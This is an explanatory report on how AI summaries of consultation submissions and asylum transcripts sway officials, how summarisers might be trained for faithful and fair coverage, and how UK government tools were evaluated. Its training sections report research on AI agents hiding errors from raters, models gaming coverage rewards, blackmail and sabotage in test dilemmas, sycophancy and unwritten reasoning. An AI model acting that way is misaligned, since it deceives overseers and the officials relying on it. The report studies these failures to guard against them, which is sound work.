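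Summaries of benefits influenced people more when they said they knew little about the subject, but familiarity made little difference to the effect of summaries of harms. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page, so the page may have affected their answers. People who generally trusted AI tended to move further towards the summary's stance.

### Reading the summary before the sources

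Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether it matters if people read a summary before or after its sources. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and a third time after reading whichever they had not yet read. The researchers had edited each of Amazon's summaries into a positive and a negative version that covered the same features. The four reviews were also either all positive or all negative, and they contradicted the summary half the time.

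The table shows how far the summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction, in points on the five-point scale. The figures come from the study's regression coefficients and apply to someone whose previous rating was average.

| Summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Summaries had about twice as much influence when people read them first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received. But the reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources disagreed, the reviews moved ratings about 0.7 points further than the summary did. The reviews could therefore still correct a first impression from the summary. However, everyone in the experiment had to read the reviews, which a busy official could skip.

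Negative summaries had far more influence than positive ones. This may be partly because the product descriptions had already made a good impression, leaving ratings little room to rise. Xu and colleagues found no such difference in influence, although their participants considered summaries of harms more useful. The evidence is too mixed to conclude that officials would give objections more weight than support.

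Participants also seemed to underrate the summaries. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Some participants may have known that a summary had swayed them and still found the reviews more helpful. Even so, people's own accounts are a poor measure of influence, so there is reason to be cautious about asylum caseworkers' reports that the summary tool did not influence their decisions.

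When the summary and the reviews agreed, 89% of participants felt they had all the information they needed, compared with 81% when the two conflicted. An official who reads only a summary never sees such a conflict, and may feel well informed for that reason.

### When a summary changes the tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* now includes an experiment on people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

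This effect is much larger than those in the search experiment because the researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone, for example from negative to positive. Such reversals are rare. In the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had a model classify each text as positive, neutral or negative before and after summarising. Only 1.4 to 2.2% of product reviews went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy.

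The experiment therefore shows how much damage a badly distorted summary can do, but not the effect of an average one. The more relevant figure for submissions comes from news interviews, where summarizing changed 9 to 13% of texts from negative to neutral. Turning a resident's anger into "concern" is the same kind of change, and nobody has measured how it affects an official's decision.

### False balance and conformity

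Readers of political discussions have to weigh opposing views. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated online discussions and tested AI summaries that either described the arguments in prose or gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages moved people further towards the majority view than reading the comments alone did. The prose summaries made polarised discussions look balanced, and readers changed their opinions less.

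*Narratives and Perspectives*, a review of the study from the CHI 2026 map, notes that a language model wrote the discussions and that the experiment fixed people's reading time. The participants were American and read about political topics on which many people already have opinions. Results may differ for officials reading about an unfamiliar technical question.

Still, a department faces both risks. If the night-flight summary gives residents and freight firms a paragraph each and no numbers, the regulator may think opinion is evenly divided. If it opens with "82.5% support the ban", the regulator may be more inclined to believe that the residents are right about everything, including the number of jobs, which most of their letters do not mention.

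### Trust in the text

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied better-prepared readers. They asked 69 people with training relevant to machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one, to rate summaries of research papers. Some were the researchers' originals, some were written entirely by a small language model, and others were originals that the model had edited.

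The readers could not reliably tell who had written each summary, though they were confident that they could. They rated the edited summaries highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those written entirely by the model lowest. Their beliefs about who had written a summary also affected their ratings, even when those beliefs were wrong.

The ratings measure how trustworthy a summary seemed, not whether it matched the paper. They suggest that expertise in a subject does not make someone good at recognising machine-written text, and that careful editing can increase trust. When a department's staff polish an AI draft before it reaches the minister, the draft may look more reliable even if nobody has compared it with the submissions.

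### Experiments on officials

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without questioning it or looking for more information. People may follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the output leaves out. For example, a regulator might overlook the medical flights because they are not in the summary. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a computer's advice even when it is right.

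*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 9.0% is 143 out of 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the advice was correct. If so, the public followed more than 9.0% of the wrong advice they received. The cadets' lower rate may reflect their training, but they also differ from the public in age, education and much else.

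In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. They also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used for childcare benefits had made them more careful.

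A summary gives selective readers more to choose from than a single recommendation does. A regulator who already favours the ban could remember the residents' letters and forget the freight report, even though the summary includes both. The Dutch experiments did not test this.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines real decisions by staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, who used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores. This is encouraging, but they had other information about the family to compare with the score. An official who reads only a summary has nothing to compare it with, so even an experienced one may not notice that the hospitals are missing.

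Working conditions also affect reliance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance on computers, while accountability to others reduces it. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and use more information. Ministers and regulators usually face complex tasks, time pressure and accountability at once, so it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

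### How far the results apply to officials

The effect sizes for shoppers and search users should not be applied to officials. Half of Xu's participants finished the whole study in under five minutes, and nothing depended on their answers. An official may know the subject well, has to give reasons, and may face a court challenge. These differences would probably reduce the effect of slanted wording. But officials often see only the summary, which could increase its influence, while most participants could also see the sources.

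The effect of reading order is more likely to carry over, because it does not depend on readers being careless. Anyone new to a dispute needs a first account of it, and the summary often provides one.

None of these experiments gave officials a summary of contested submissions and measured what they decided. A study would need about 250 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.25 reliably, and few departments have 500 officials who make such decisions. A material omission should be easier to study because its effect could be much larger. A department could give 20 officials the night-flight summary with the hospitals' point and another 20 the same summary without it, then count how many in each group ask for an exemption. A result of 15 in one group and two in the other would be convincing even with so few officials.

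### Showing sources before the summary

Wang's results support giving the official a few original submissions before the summary. For the night-flight ban, these could be the campaign letter, one resident's own letter, the main pages of the freight report, a letter proposing a curfew and a letter from a hospital. The official could read them in perhaps 20 minutes. Reading originals first is most useful when the decision is important, the subject is new to the official, or a submission would lose much of its force in summary. It may not be worth the time for a routine decision on which submitters mostly agree.

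The originals will also influence the official, so the selection has to be fair. In Wang's experiment, four reviews that were all negative lowered people's ratings wherever they appeared. A moving letter from one resident could also sway the official. Whoever drafted the ban should not choose the submissions. The department should include at least one for each main position and each material point, and draw it at random where several make the same point.

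Moving the summary further down the page is not enough, because people can easily skip to it. In Xu's experiment, summaries at the top shifted attitudes only slightly more than summaries in the middle ($d$ of 0.10 for benefits and 0.17 for harms), and position made no detectable difference to views on policy. A system could instead open the selected letters first and show the summary once the official has gone through them.

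### Whether people open source references

Search users rarely follow links from a summary. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches by the Pew Research Center (2025), in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary and 15% when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The comparison was not randomised, and Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need no further reading. Officials also have a legal duty that search users do not, but a department should not assume that officials will open source references just because the summary contains them.

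References are still necessary for staff who check the draft, and for anyone who later challenges the decision. For the official, the most important evidence should be on the page itself. A note on the hospitals could include a sentence from one of their letters:

> Six hospitals write that the draft does not exempt emergency medical flights. One explains: "Our helicopter cannot wait until the morning" (letter 31).

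Quotations let the regulator read some of the original without clicking on anything. They take up space, so the summary should reserve them for material points and for arguments that lose force in paraphrase. It should also treat the positions comparably, since quoting residents but paraphrasing freight firms would give the residents' case more force.

### Whether warnings help

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to help much. Wang's participants already preferred the reviews and often distrusted the summaries, but the summaries influenced them anyway. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in people and organisations. A warning that lowers trust in every summary equally doesn't help an official tell a good summary from a bad one, and it could lead the official to disregard an accurate point about medical flights.

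The department should still disclose that a model wrote the draft, because the official and the submitters ought to know how the decision was prepared. But a warning has to be specific to help the official read critically. An official who reads "This summary leaves out 14 minor positions, which are in the attached list" or "No member of staff has read the 40 freight letters in full" knows what to check. None of these experiments tested warnings like these on officials.

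Making people think before they accept a computer's answer may work better than a warning. Wang and colleagues point to earlier research on "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt the decision, for example by asking people for their own answer before showing them the computer's. The system could ask the official to write down the main questions the decision depends on, then show which of those questions the summary answers. It should not ask the official to commit to a decision before considering the submissions, because that could suggest a closed mind.

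The form on which the official records the decision can also help. If it lists each material point and requires a short response to each, the official has to say what will happen to emergency flights. This uses the effect of accountability and produces a record that submitters and courts can examine. A system that filled in the responses automatically would defeat the form's purpose.

### Showing numbers without inviting conformity

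Leaving out the numbers would reduce the pressure to conform but could create the false balance that Govers and colleagues found. The summary should therefore keep them and make clear what each number measures. A sensible approach is to report support for the ban in one place and disputed facts in another:

> Of 400 submissions, 330 support the ban, including 240 copies of one campaign letter. Another 40 oppose it, 24 propose a partial curfew and six take no side. The freight firms' report predicts 3,000 lost jobs. It counts all staff at firms with night flights, including day workers, and the residents' health study disputes this method.

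The paragraph on jobs gives no count of supporters, so the size of the majority is less likely to affect how the regulator judges the jobs figure. Large percentages, coloured bars and pie charts at the top of the page would make the majority more prominent than the regulator needs.

This layout is inferred from experiments on online discussions, and it could fail with officials who are under political pressure to follow the majority. A department can easily test it by giving different versions of the page to colleagues who have not seen the submissions, and asking them to estimate how many submitters support the ban and how many jobs would be lost. A good version would let them estimate the support accurately without letting it influence their estimate of the job losses.

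## Training an assistant to summarise faithfully

Developers often train language models on people's ratings. A rater compares two texts, and training makes the model more likely to write texts like the preferred one. A rater who has not read the submissions cannot see what a summary of them leaves out. Such a rater may well prefer a smooth night-flight summary to one that breaks off from noise and jobs to explain a gap in the draft. Thousands of choices like that would teach the model to leave out awkward points that few people raised.

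*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem theoretically. In one example, an AI agent runs commands on a computer and the rater sees only a log. An agent that hides its error messages produces a cleaner log, and a rater who isn't suspicious enough will reward it. An agent may also do worse work to look better, which the paper calls overjustification. Similarly, a summariser might fill its text with figures and references to look thorough.

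### From ratings to written rewards

For the 2020 paper *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, OpenAI researchers had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model to predict which summaries people would prefer, then trained the summariser to score well with that model. People preferred its summaries to those of a much larger model that had only imitated examples. But when the researchers took this training too far, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. The posts were also short enough for raters to read, whereas 400 submissions would be too long.

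Two years later, OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws, because the models had the source text and their criticisms could show readers what to look for.

Judge models now do much of the rating. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes the instructions for one such judge, which define coverage as poor when someone reading the summary would miss several important pieces of information. The judge receives the original post as well as the summary, so it can at least look for omissions.

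Two training methods are common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of texts and makes the better one more probable and the worse one less so. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several texts for the same input and gives each a reward $R_i$, a number that says how good it is. It then calculates

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and makes texts with a positive $A_i$ more probable. The developer can write the formula for the reward, so it can include omissions if something can detect them.

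### What a developer can train on

The simplest way to train the assistant is to give it examples to imitate. A department with position lists from past consultations can pair each set of submissions with its list and a summary that staff have checked. The model then learns to write the list before the summary. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) used a similar format for a different task, answering questions on which people hold several defensible views. The models listed the viewpoints, then wrote prose. The rewards for content depended only on the list, but the prose improved too.

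A model trained on examples written by another model may inherit that model's habits. Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting bad examples often fails to remove an unwanted trait. A version of Google's Gemini was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Having another model answer a small set of the training prompts removed these traits, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. If a department's example summaries come from a model that neglects small groups, the department should therefore have someone else rewrite them.

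A second model with access to the sources can also provide a training signal by comparing drafts. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had a small Llama model write nine draft summaries of what the American left or right had written about a topic. The second model chose the draft with the best coverage and faithfulness. They then used DPO to train the Llama model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring drafts. Human annotators checked the results against the key points in the articles.

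| Method | Key points covered | Summary's points supported | Key points omitted per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 34.7% | 64.2% | 3.06 |
| Best of nine drafts | 41.0% | 67.3% | 2.88 |
| After training | 43.7% | 72.4% | 2.50 |

Choosing between drafts produced about 70% of the gain in coverage without any training, so a department that can't train a model can still use this method. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own draft helped less. After revising, the model omitted 2.91 points and invented slightly more than before. Even the trained model missed more than half of the key points. Current models are much stronger, but training on coverage may still not produce complete summaries.

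A developer can also reward factual consistency. Every automatic measure of consistency makes its own mistakes, so *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several. A consistency reward is especially important when a model is also rewarded for informativeness, because rewarding informativeness alone encourages speculation. *MaxIM* (2026) trains models to keep a running summary up to date. In tests on chatbot conversations, contradictions rose from 4.27% to 6.48% without its consistency reward.

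*SUMONE* (2026), which summarises the past work of AI agents, tests coverage by hiding part of the original and having a model reconstruct it from the summary. A judge then scores how much of the hidden part the model recovered and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The hidden part in the night flights example could be the hospitals' letters. If a model that sees only the summary can't reconstruct what the hospitals want, the summary gets less reward.

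The people whose letters are summarised can also rate the summaries, since they know what they wrote. They should rate accuracy, because asking whether they like the summary would reward flattery. The developer should average the ratings for each position separately and train on the lowest average, so that six ratings from hospitals aren't outweighed in a pool of 400. Collecting these ratings takes time, but the trained judge from the deliberation benchmark doesn't predict them accurately enough to replace them.

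### Training for fairness between groups

Several researchers have studied how to make summaries treat opposed groups fairly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, argue that fairness should not mean dividing the text in proportion to the number of documents. If two thirds of a hotel's reviews praise the same two things and one third make four different complaints, a proportional summary has to repeat the praise. They propose a measure called Equal Coverage:

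$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k - p|$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $p_k$ is the probability that a random document from group $k$ supports a random sentence of the summary, and $p$ is that probability for a random document from the whole set. A value of zero means the summary is perfectly fair.

Suppose a night-flight summary has one sentence for each of the four main positions, and each submission supports only the sentence about its own position. Then $p_k$ is 1/4 for every group and $EC$ is zero. Without the hospitals' sentence, $p_k$ is 1/3 for three groups and zero for the hospitals, while $p$ is 0.328. $EC$ rises to 0.086, almost entirely because of the hospitals' six letters. The formula weights every group equally, so it protects the hospitals well, provided someone has labelled them as a group.

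A second measure, Coverage Parity, detects whether a system favours the same group across many summaries. It averages each group's advantage or disadvantage over the collection, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Li and her colleagues tested 13 models on reviews, tweets and news, and almost all the models systematically over-represented some groups. Larger models were fairer in four of the six families.

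*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) uses these measures in a training method called FairPO. The model summarises a set of documents, and a program finds which group the summary favours most and which it neglects most. The model then writes two more summaries, one with some of the favoured group's documents removed and one with some of the neglected group's removed. The fairest of the three summaries becomes the preferred text in a training pair, and the least fair becomes the rejected text. Training gives more weight to pairs that counteract the model's usual bias.

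The table shows the results before and after training. Lower numbers are fairer.

| Model | Unfairness within each summary (Equal Coverage) | Lean across all summaries (Coverage Parity) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14 → 4.53 | 1.30 → 0.50 |
| Mistral | 5.12 → 4.04 | 1.57 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11 → 4.15 | 1.35 → 0.46 |

Training reduced the overall lean towards one side across all summaries by 62 to 73%, but reduced unfairness within each summary by only 12 to 21%. The models mostly stopped favouring the same side every time. This helps a department that runs fifty consultations a year much more than a regulator who reads a single summary. In a small check, people judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and ordinary DPO's fairer in nine.

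FairPO would not help the hospitals, because it considers only groups with more than a set share of the documents, which was 10% in the experiments. Of the 400 night-flight submissions, only the supporters of the ban exceed that share, since the freight side has exactly 10%. The experiments also used sets of 8 to 30 short texts, so nobody knows how well FairPO works on hundreds of letters.

Prompting takes fewer resources than training. When the researchers told the models how the documents divided between groups, fairness improved, but less than with FairPO. Quality also fell, and for Gemma 2 a judge model preferred the original summaries by 43 to 51 percentage points. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) report in *REFER* that prompts framing the task in terms of frequencies improve fairness, especially with larger models. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level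 Aggregation* (2026), smaller models may not extract the frequencies reliably. A position list avoids this problem because a program can do the counting.

### A combined reward

A reward for summaries of submissions could combine four terms:

$$R = C + P + 2M - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

$C$ is factual consistency, $P$ is position recall, $M$ is the share of material points reported, $L$ is the length and $L_{\max}$ is the word limit. The weights are illustrative.

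Suppose the night-flight list contains the four main positions, which are all material, and the second car park, which is immaterial, and the summary is limited to 400 words. The first draft reads smoothly but leaves out the hospitals. The second draft includes them but misdates the health study.

| | Smooth draft | Fuller draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 10 of 10 | 11 of 12 |
| Positions reported | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
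| Material points reported | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Length | 300 words | 360 words |
| Reward | 2.73 | 3.27 |

The smooth draft scores 1 + 0.6 + 1.5 − 0.375 = 2.725, and the fuller one scores 0.917 + 0.8 + 2 − 0.45 = 3.267. Training would therefore make the fuller draft more probable, and someone could then correct the date. If the score included only the terms for consistency and length, the smooth draft would score higher, with 0.63 against 0.47.

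This formula can fail to discourage omissions when the list of positions is long. With 20 positions, all material, leaving one out would lower the score by 0.15, and cutting 120 words would raise it by the same amount. The length penalty should therefore apply only above the word limit.

Requiring a summary to include every material point would also prevent such trades. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) similarly treats fairness as a constraint that the summary must satisfy. But a pass-or-fail reward gives the model little to learn from early in training. If all eight drafts in a group miss something, they all fail, and a draft with one omission gets no more credit than one with ten. A developer can reward the share of material points included during training, and apply the strict requirement when deciding whether a summary may go to an official.

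The weights need testing, because a term that varies more between drafts has more influence. If consistency is always between 0.95 and 1 but recall ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the model will learn mainly from recall. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) divides each weight by the standard deviation of its term, then doubles the weight of the most important term. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) uses hypervolume, which in its simplest form is the product of the scores. A product favours balanced drafts, since one score near zero makes the reward small.

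### How a model can game the reward

A model learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks the developer didn't foresee. The easiest way to raise coverage is to write more. When Fu and colleagues trained a model without a penalty for repetition, its answers kept getting longer after the first 20 training steps, which they call reward hacking. Adding a reward for distinct viewpoints stabilised the length without reducing coverage. But giving that reward too much weight did reduce coverage, which fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five viewpoints when the weights were equal.

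A model can also mention every position without explaining any. The sentence "Respondents raised concerns about noise, jobs and health" might earn credit for three positions. Fu and colleagues had a similar problem, because their similarity measure could match several generated sentences to the same reference viewpoint. They required one-to-one matches and masked common words from the question, so that two sentences would not match merely because both mentioned the question's subject. Without this matching method, the score on five-viewpoint questions fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

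One-to-one matching can wrongly penalise a sentence that properly reports two positions, so the developer should split sentences into claims before matching. The judge should also give credit for material points only if the draft contains what a good dissent note would.

Rewards for equal coverage can produce false balance. A model could earn full marks by giving one sentence each to the 24 supporters of a curfew and the 330 supporters of the ban, without stating the numbers. It could also make a weak argument sound stronger so that the two sides seem equally strong. A program can check that each position appears with the right count, and the consistency term should penalise any argument that the submitter didn't make.

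A model trained for consistency can score well by making only claims too vague to be called wrong, or by copying sentences from the submissions. Copying did not explain the gains that Ri and colleagues found, since 95% of the four-word sequences in the trained model's summaries were new, compared with 93% before training. They also sensibly used different judge models for training and for the automatic evaluation, because a summariser can learn which errors one judge misses, and that judge would then score it too highly.

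### Whether general principles carry over

A developer can't write a reward for every kind of dispute, but teaching the model why an official needs a fair account might help it with cases the training never covered. The best evidence for this approach comes from a very different task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model they started with did one of these things in 22% of cases.

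Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice produced the same improvement. This set was less like the test, and the model trained on it also did better in a broader audit.

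Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

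None of this work tested summaries of submissions. Principles seem most likely to help a model stay impartial, for example by not making the freight firms sound evasive because the regulator wants the ban. They are less likely to help it find six letters among 400, which depends more on skill and a good procedure than on good values. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to game a reward that encourages it. If training rewards vague mentions of minority views, a model may still learn to write them even if it can explain why those views matter.

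A developer could test whether explanations help by training two copies of a model. One would train on checked summaries alone, and the other on the same summaries with a short explanation of each choice, such as "Only six hospitals raise this, but it would change the draft." Both would then summarise a kind of material neither had seen, such as a tax dispute. If the second copy reported more of the important points, the explanations would be worth including.

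### Tests for hidden partiality

A model may treat the sides differently in ways that no single summary reveals. The developer can test for this by changing something in the input that should not matter and comparing the summaries. Models word their summaries differently each time, so each version needs perhaps 20 runs. The comparison should cover which material points are included, how much space each side gets, which verbs describe it, and which position comes first. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) applies a standard significance test to the difference in coverage between left and right, and the same test would work here.

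Swapping the names on two submissions shows whether the model treats one side's claims as more reliable. In the night-flight case, the developer could swap the names on the freight report and the health study and leave the rest of both texts unchanged. Some differences between the resulting summaries are legitimate, because freight firms know their own payrolls and residents don't. The clearest test uses two invented studies with the same method and opposite results, and swaps only the names.

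Reversing the order of the submissions tests for the position effects that Cunningham and colleagues found in parliamentary debates. But a letter near the middle stays near the middle. Letter 203 of 400, from one of the hospitals, would become number 198. The developer should therefore shuffle the submissions as well. Shuffling also changes which letters share a batch.

**Stating a preference** in the instructions tests for sycophancy. In some runs the developer adds a sentence such as "The regulator hopes to confirm the ban this week". In others the developer writes that the regulator hopes to drop it, or states no preference. Suppose the summary mentions the medical flights in 19 of 20 runs with no stated preference, but in only 11 of 20 when the regulator wants the ban. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The test should also include hints, because a real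 file may contain a press release in which the minister has already praised the ban.

Reading the model's written reasoning cannot replace these comparisons. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore favour the regulator's preferred outcome without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

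If a model fails the preference test, the first remedy is to keep the official's wishes out of its instructions and files where possible. If the developer retrains the model, they should keep some versions of each test out of the training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in their test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A summariser trained on the freight and residents swap might pass it and still favour landlords over tenants.

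## Testing and monitoring summaries in government

A developer's tests can show that a model favours one side, but only the department that uses it can find out how it performs on real submissions. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, made an early attempt in 2024. It had Meta's Llama2-70B model and its own staff summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and markers who did not know who had written each summary gave the model 47% and the staff 81%. The model was weak even for its time, so the scores are no guide to current tools, but the blind comparison is still a useful design. Later British evaluations of Consult and of the asylum tool cover far more cases, but neither reports a comparison of that kind.

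### Consult and the Scottish consultation

Consult sorts consultation responses into themes that policy staff have approved. Its developers evaluated it on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew over 2,000 responses. Reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to each response and corrected any that were wrong. According to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Consult*, they changed nothing in 60% of responses, and the tool's F1 score was 0.76 out of 1.

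F1 combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall $R$ is the share of the correct labels that the tool had found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The developers' account gives only the combined score of 0.76. That could mean precision and recall are both 76%, or that one is 90% and the other 66%. If recall was 66%, the tool missed a third of the labels. Low recall would be worse for an official than low precision, because a reviewer can delete a wrong label at a glance but has to read the response to notice a missing one.

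A combined score can also hide the complete loss of a small theme. Suppose a tool sorts the 400 night-flight submissions correctly except for the six hospital letters, which it files under noise. Its F1 over all the labels is 0.985. The average of the separate F1 scores for the four positions is only 0.75, because the hospitals' score is zero. A department should ask for the score of every theme.

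The developers also report that the reviewers' corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they call the key driver of policy recommendations. The negligible effect is plausible, because large themes usually differ widely in size. In the night-flight case, a tool could lose ten of the 40 freight letters and all six hospital letters, and the order would still be noise, jobs, curfew. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that the summary kept the small themes. The ranking is the key driver only in consultations where the most common points decide the policy, and here the hospitals' point would change the draft even though it ranks last.

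The reviewers' corrections may understate the errors, since the reviewers saw Consult's labels before deciding on their own. Having a second group label a few hundred responses without seeing those labels would show how many errors the reviewers missed. Most corrections concerned a small number of themes, so staff can find the difficult themes early. The median review took 23 seconds. At that speed, one person could review 2,000 responses in about 13 hours, so a department has little reason to check only a sample.

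Members of the public who learned about Consult wanted more checking for sensitive and local issues, so that the tool would not miss critical information. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes 18 discussion sessions with 144 people. Afterwards, 60% felt positive about the tool, but only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, and 34% were not. When they chose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight.

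### Transport, planning and New Zealand

Other trials have measured speed or bias. A planning pilot in England cut the time for a task from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. The saving would still be large if staff spent several hours checking the output, but it does not show that the output was accurate. The Department for Transport has tested its own consultation tool for bias. Such tests need to include small groups with specialised knowledge, because comparing large groups such as men and women would not detect that a summary had left out six letters from hospitals.

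When New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation had a model sort the submissions on its proposed bill, staff read only 939 of the 22,821 for themes. A random sample of that size would have a 78% chance of missing a point that only six submissions raised. The model could not have caught such a point, because it recorded only support and opposition.

### The asylum pilot

The Home Office tested its asylum summaries in two eight-week phases in 2024, using two decision-making units that happened to be available. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers had the summary tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both phases, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they considered inaccurate or incomplete.

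Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, which the Home Office gives as a 32% saving. This implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers recorded their own times. The evaluation does not say they were randomly assigned to the two groups, so part of the difference may come from who was in each group. Some interviewees said they saved little time because the summary had no source references.

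Campaigners often quote the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure represents six of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey, out of 60 in the first phase. Even if those 26 were typical, the true share could be between about 11% and 42%. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Only six people answered the survey after the second phase, and the Home Office left their answers out.

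### Why unchanged decision quality is weak evidence

The Home Office also had reviewers mark a sample of decisions from both groups. They found similar proportions satisfactory in each, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor worsened the decisions. The Home Office did not publish the sample size or the proportions.

The pilot could not have shown how unchecked summaries affect decisions, because specialists removed the ones they thought faulty before caseworkers saw them. Once the tool went into general use, nearly all summaries reached caseworkers without this check.

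The sample was also too small to detect the likely harm. If reviewers had marked all 429 logged cases and found about 54% of decisions satisfactory, the two groups would have had to differ by more than 11 percentage points before anyone could rule out chance. But if 9% of summaries were faulty and one in five of those spoiled the decision, the share of satisfactory decisions would fall by only 1.8 points. Detecting such a fall reliably would take about 12,000 decisions in each group.

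The marking of decisions is also unreliable. The Home Office scores decisions in a system called Calibre, which Britain's independent borders inspector examined in 2025. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, calculated that 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, but the Home Office's analysis of the same period gave 62%, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. When senior caseworkers checked the technical specialists' assessments of decisions, only 38% were satisfactory. Scores this unreliable could easily hide a small decline in quality. Technical specialists also did the checking behind the pilot's 9% figure, so that figure is uncertain too.

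Reviewers did not mention the tool in any of their reasons for unsatisfactory decisions, but a reviewer might not recognise its effect. If a decision overlooks a threat that the claimant described on page 31 of the transcript, the decision looks the same whether the caseworker skimmed that page or the summary left out the threat. To tell the difference, the reviewer would need to compare the summary with the transcript.

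Appeals might have revealed such mistakes later, but Tuckett found that since the Home Office changed its case-management system, it had been unable to tell decision-making units how their decisions fared on appeal. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

### What happened after the rollout

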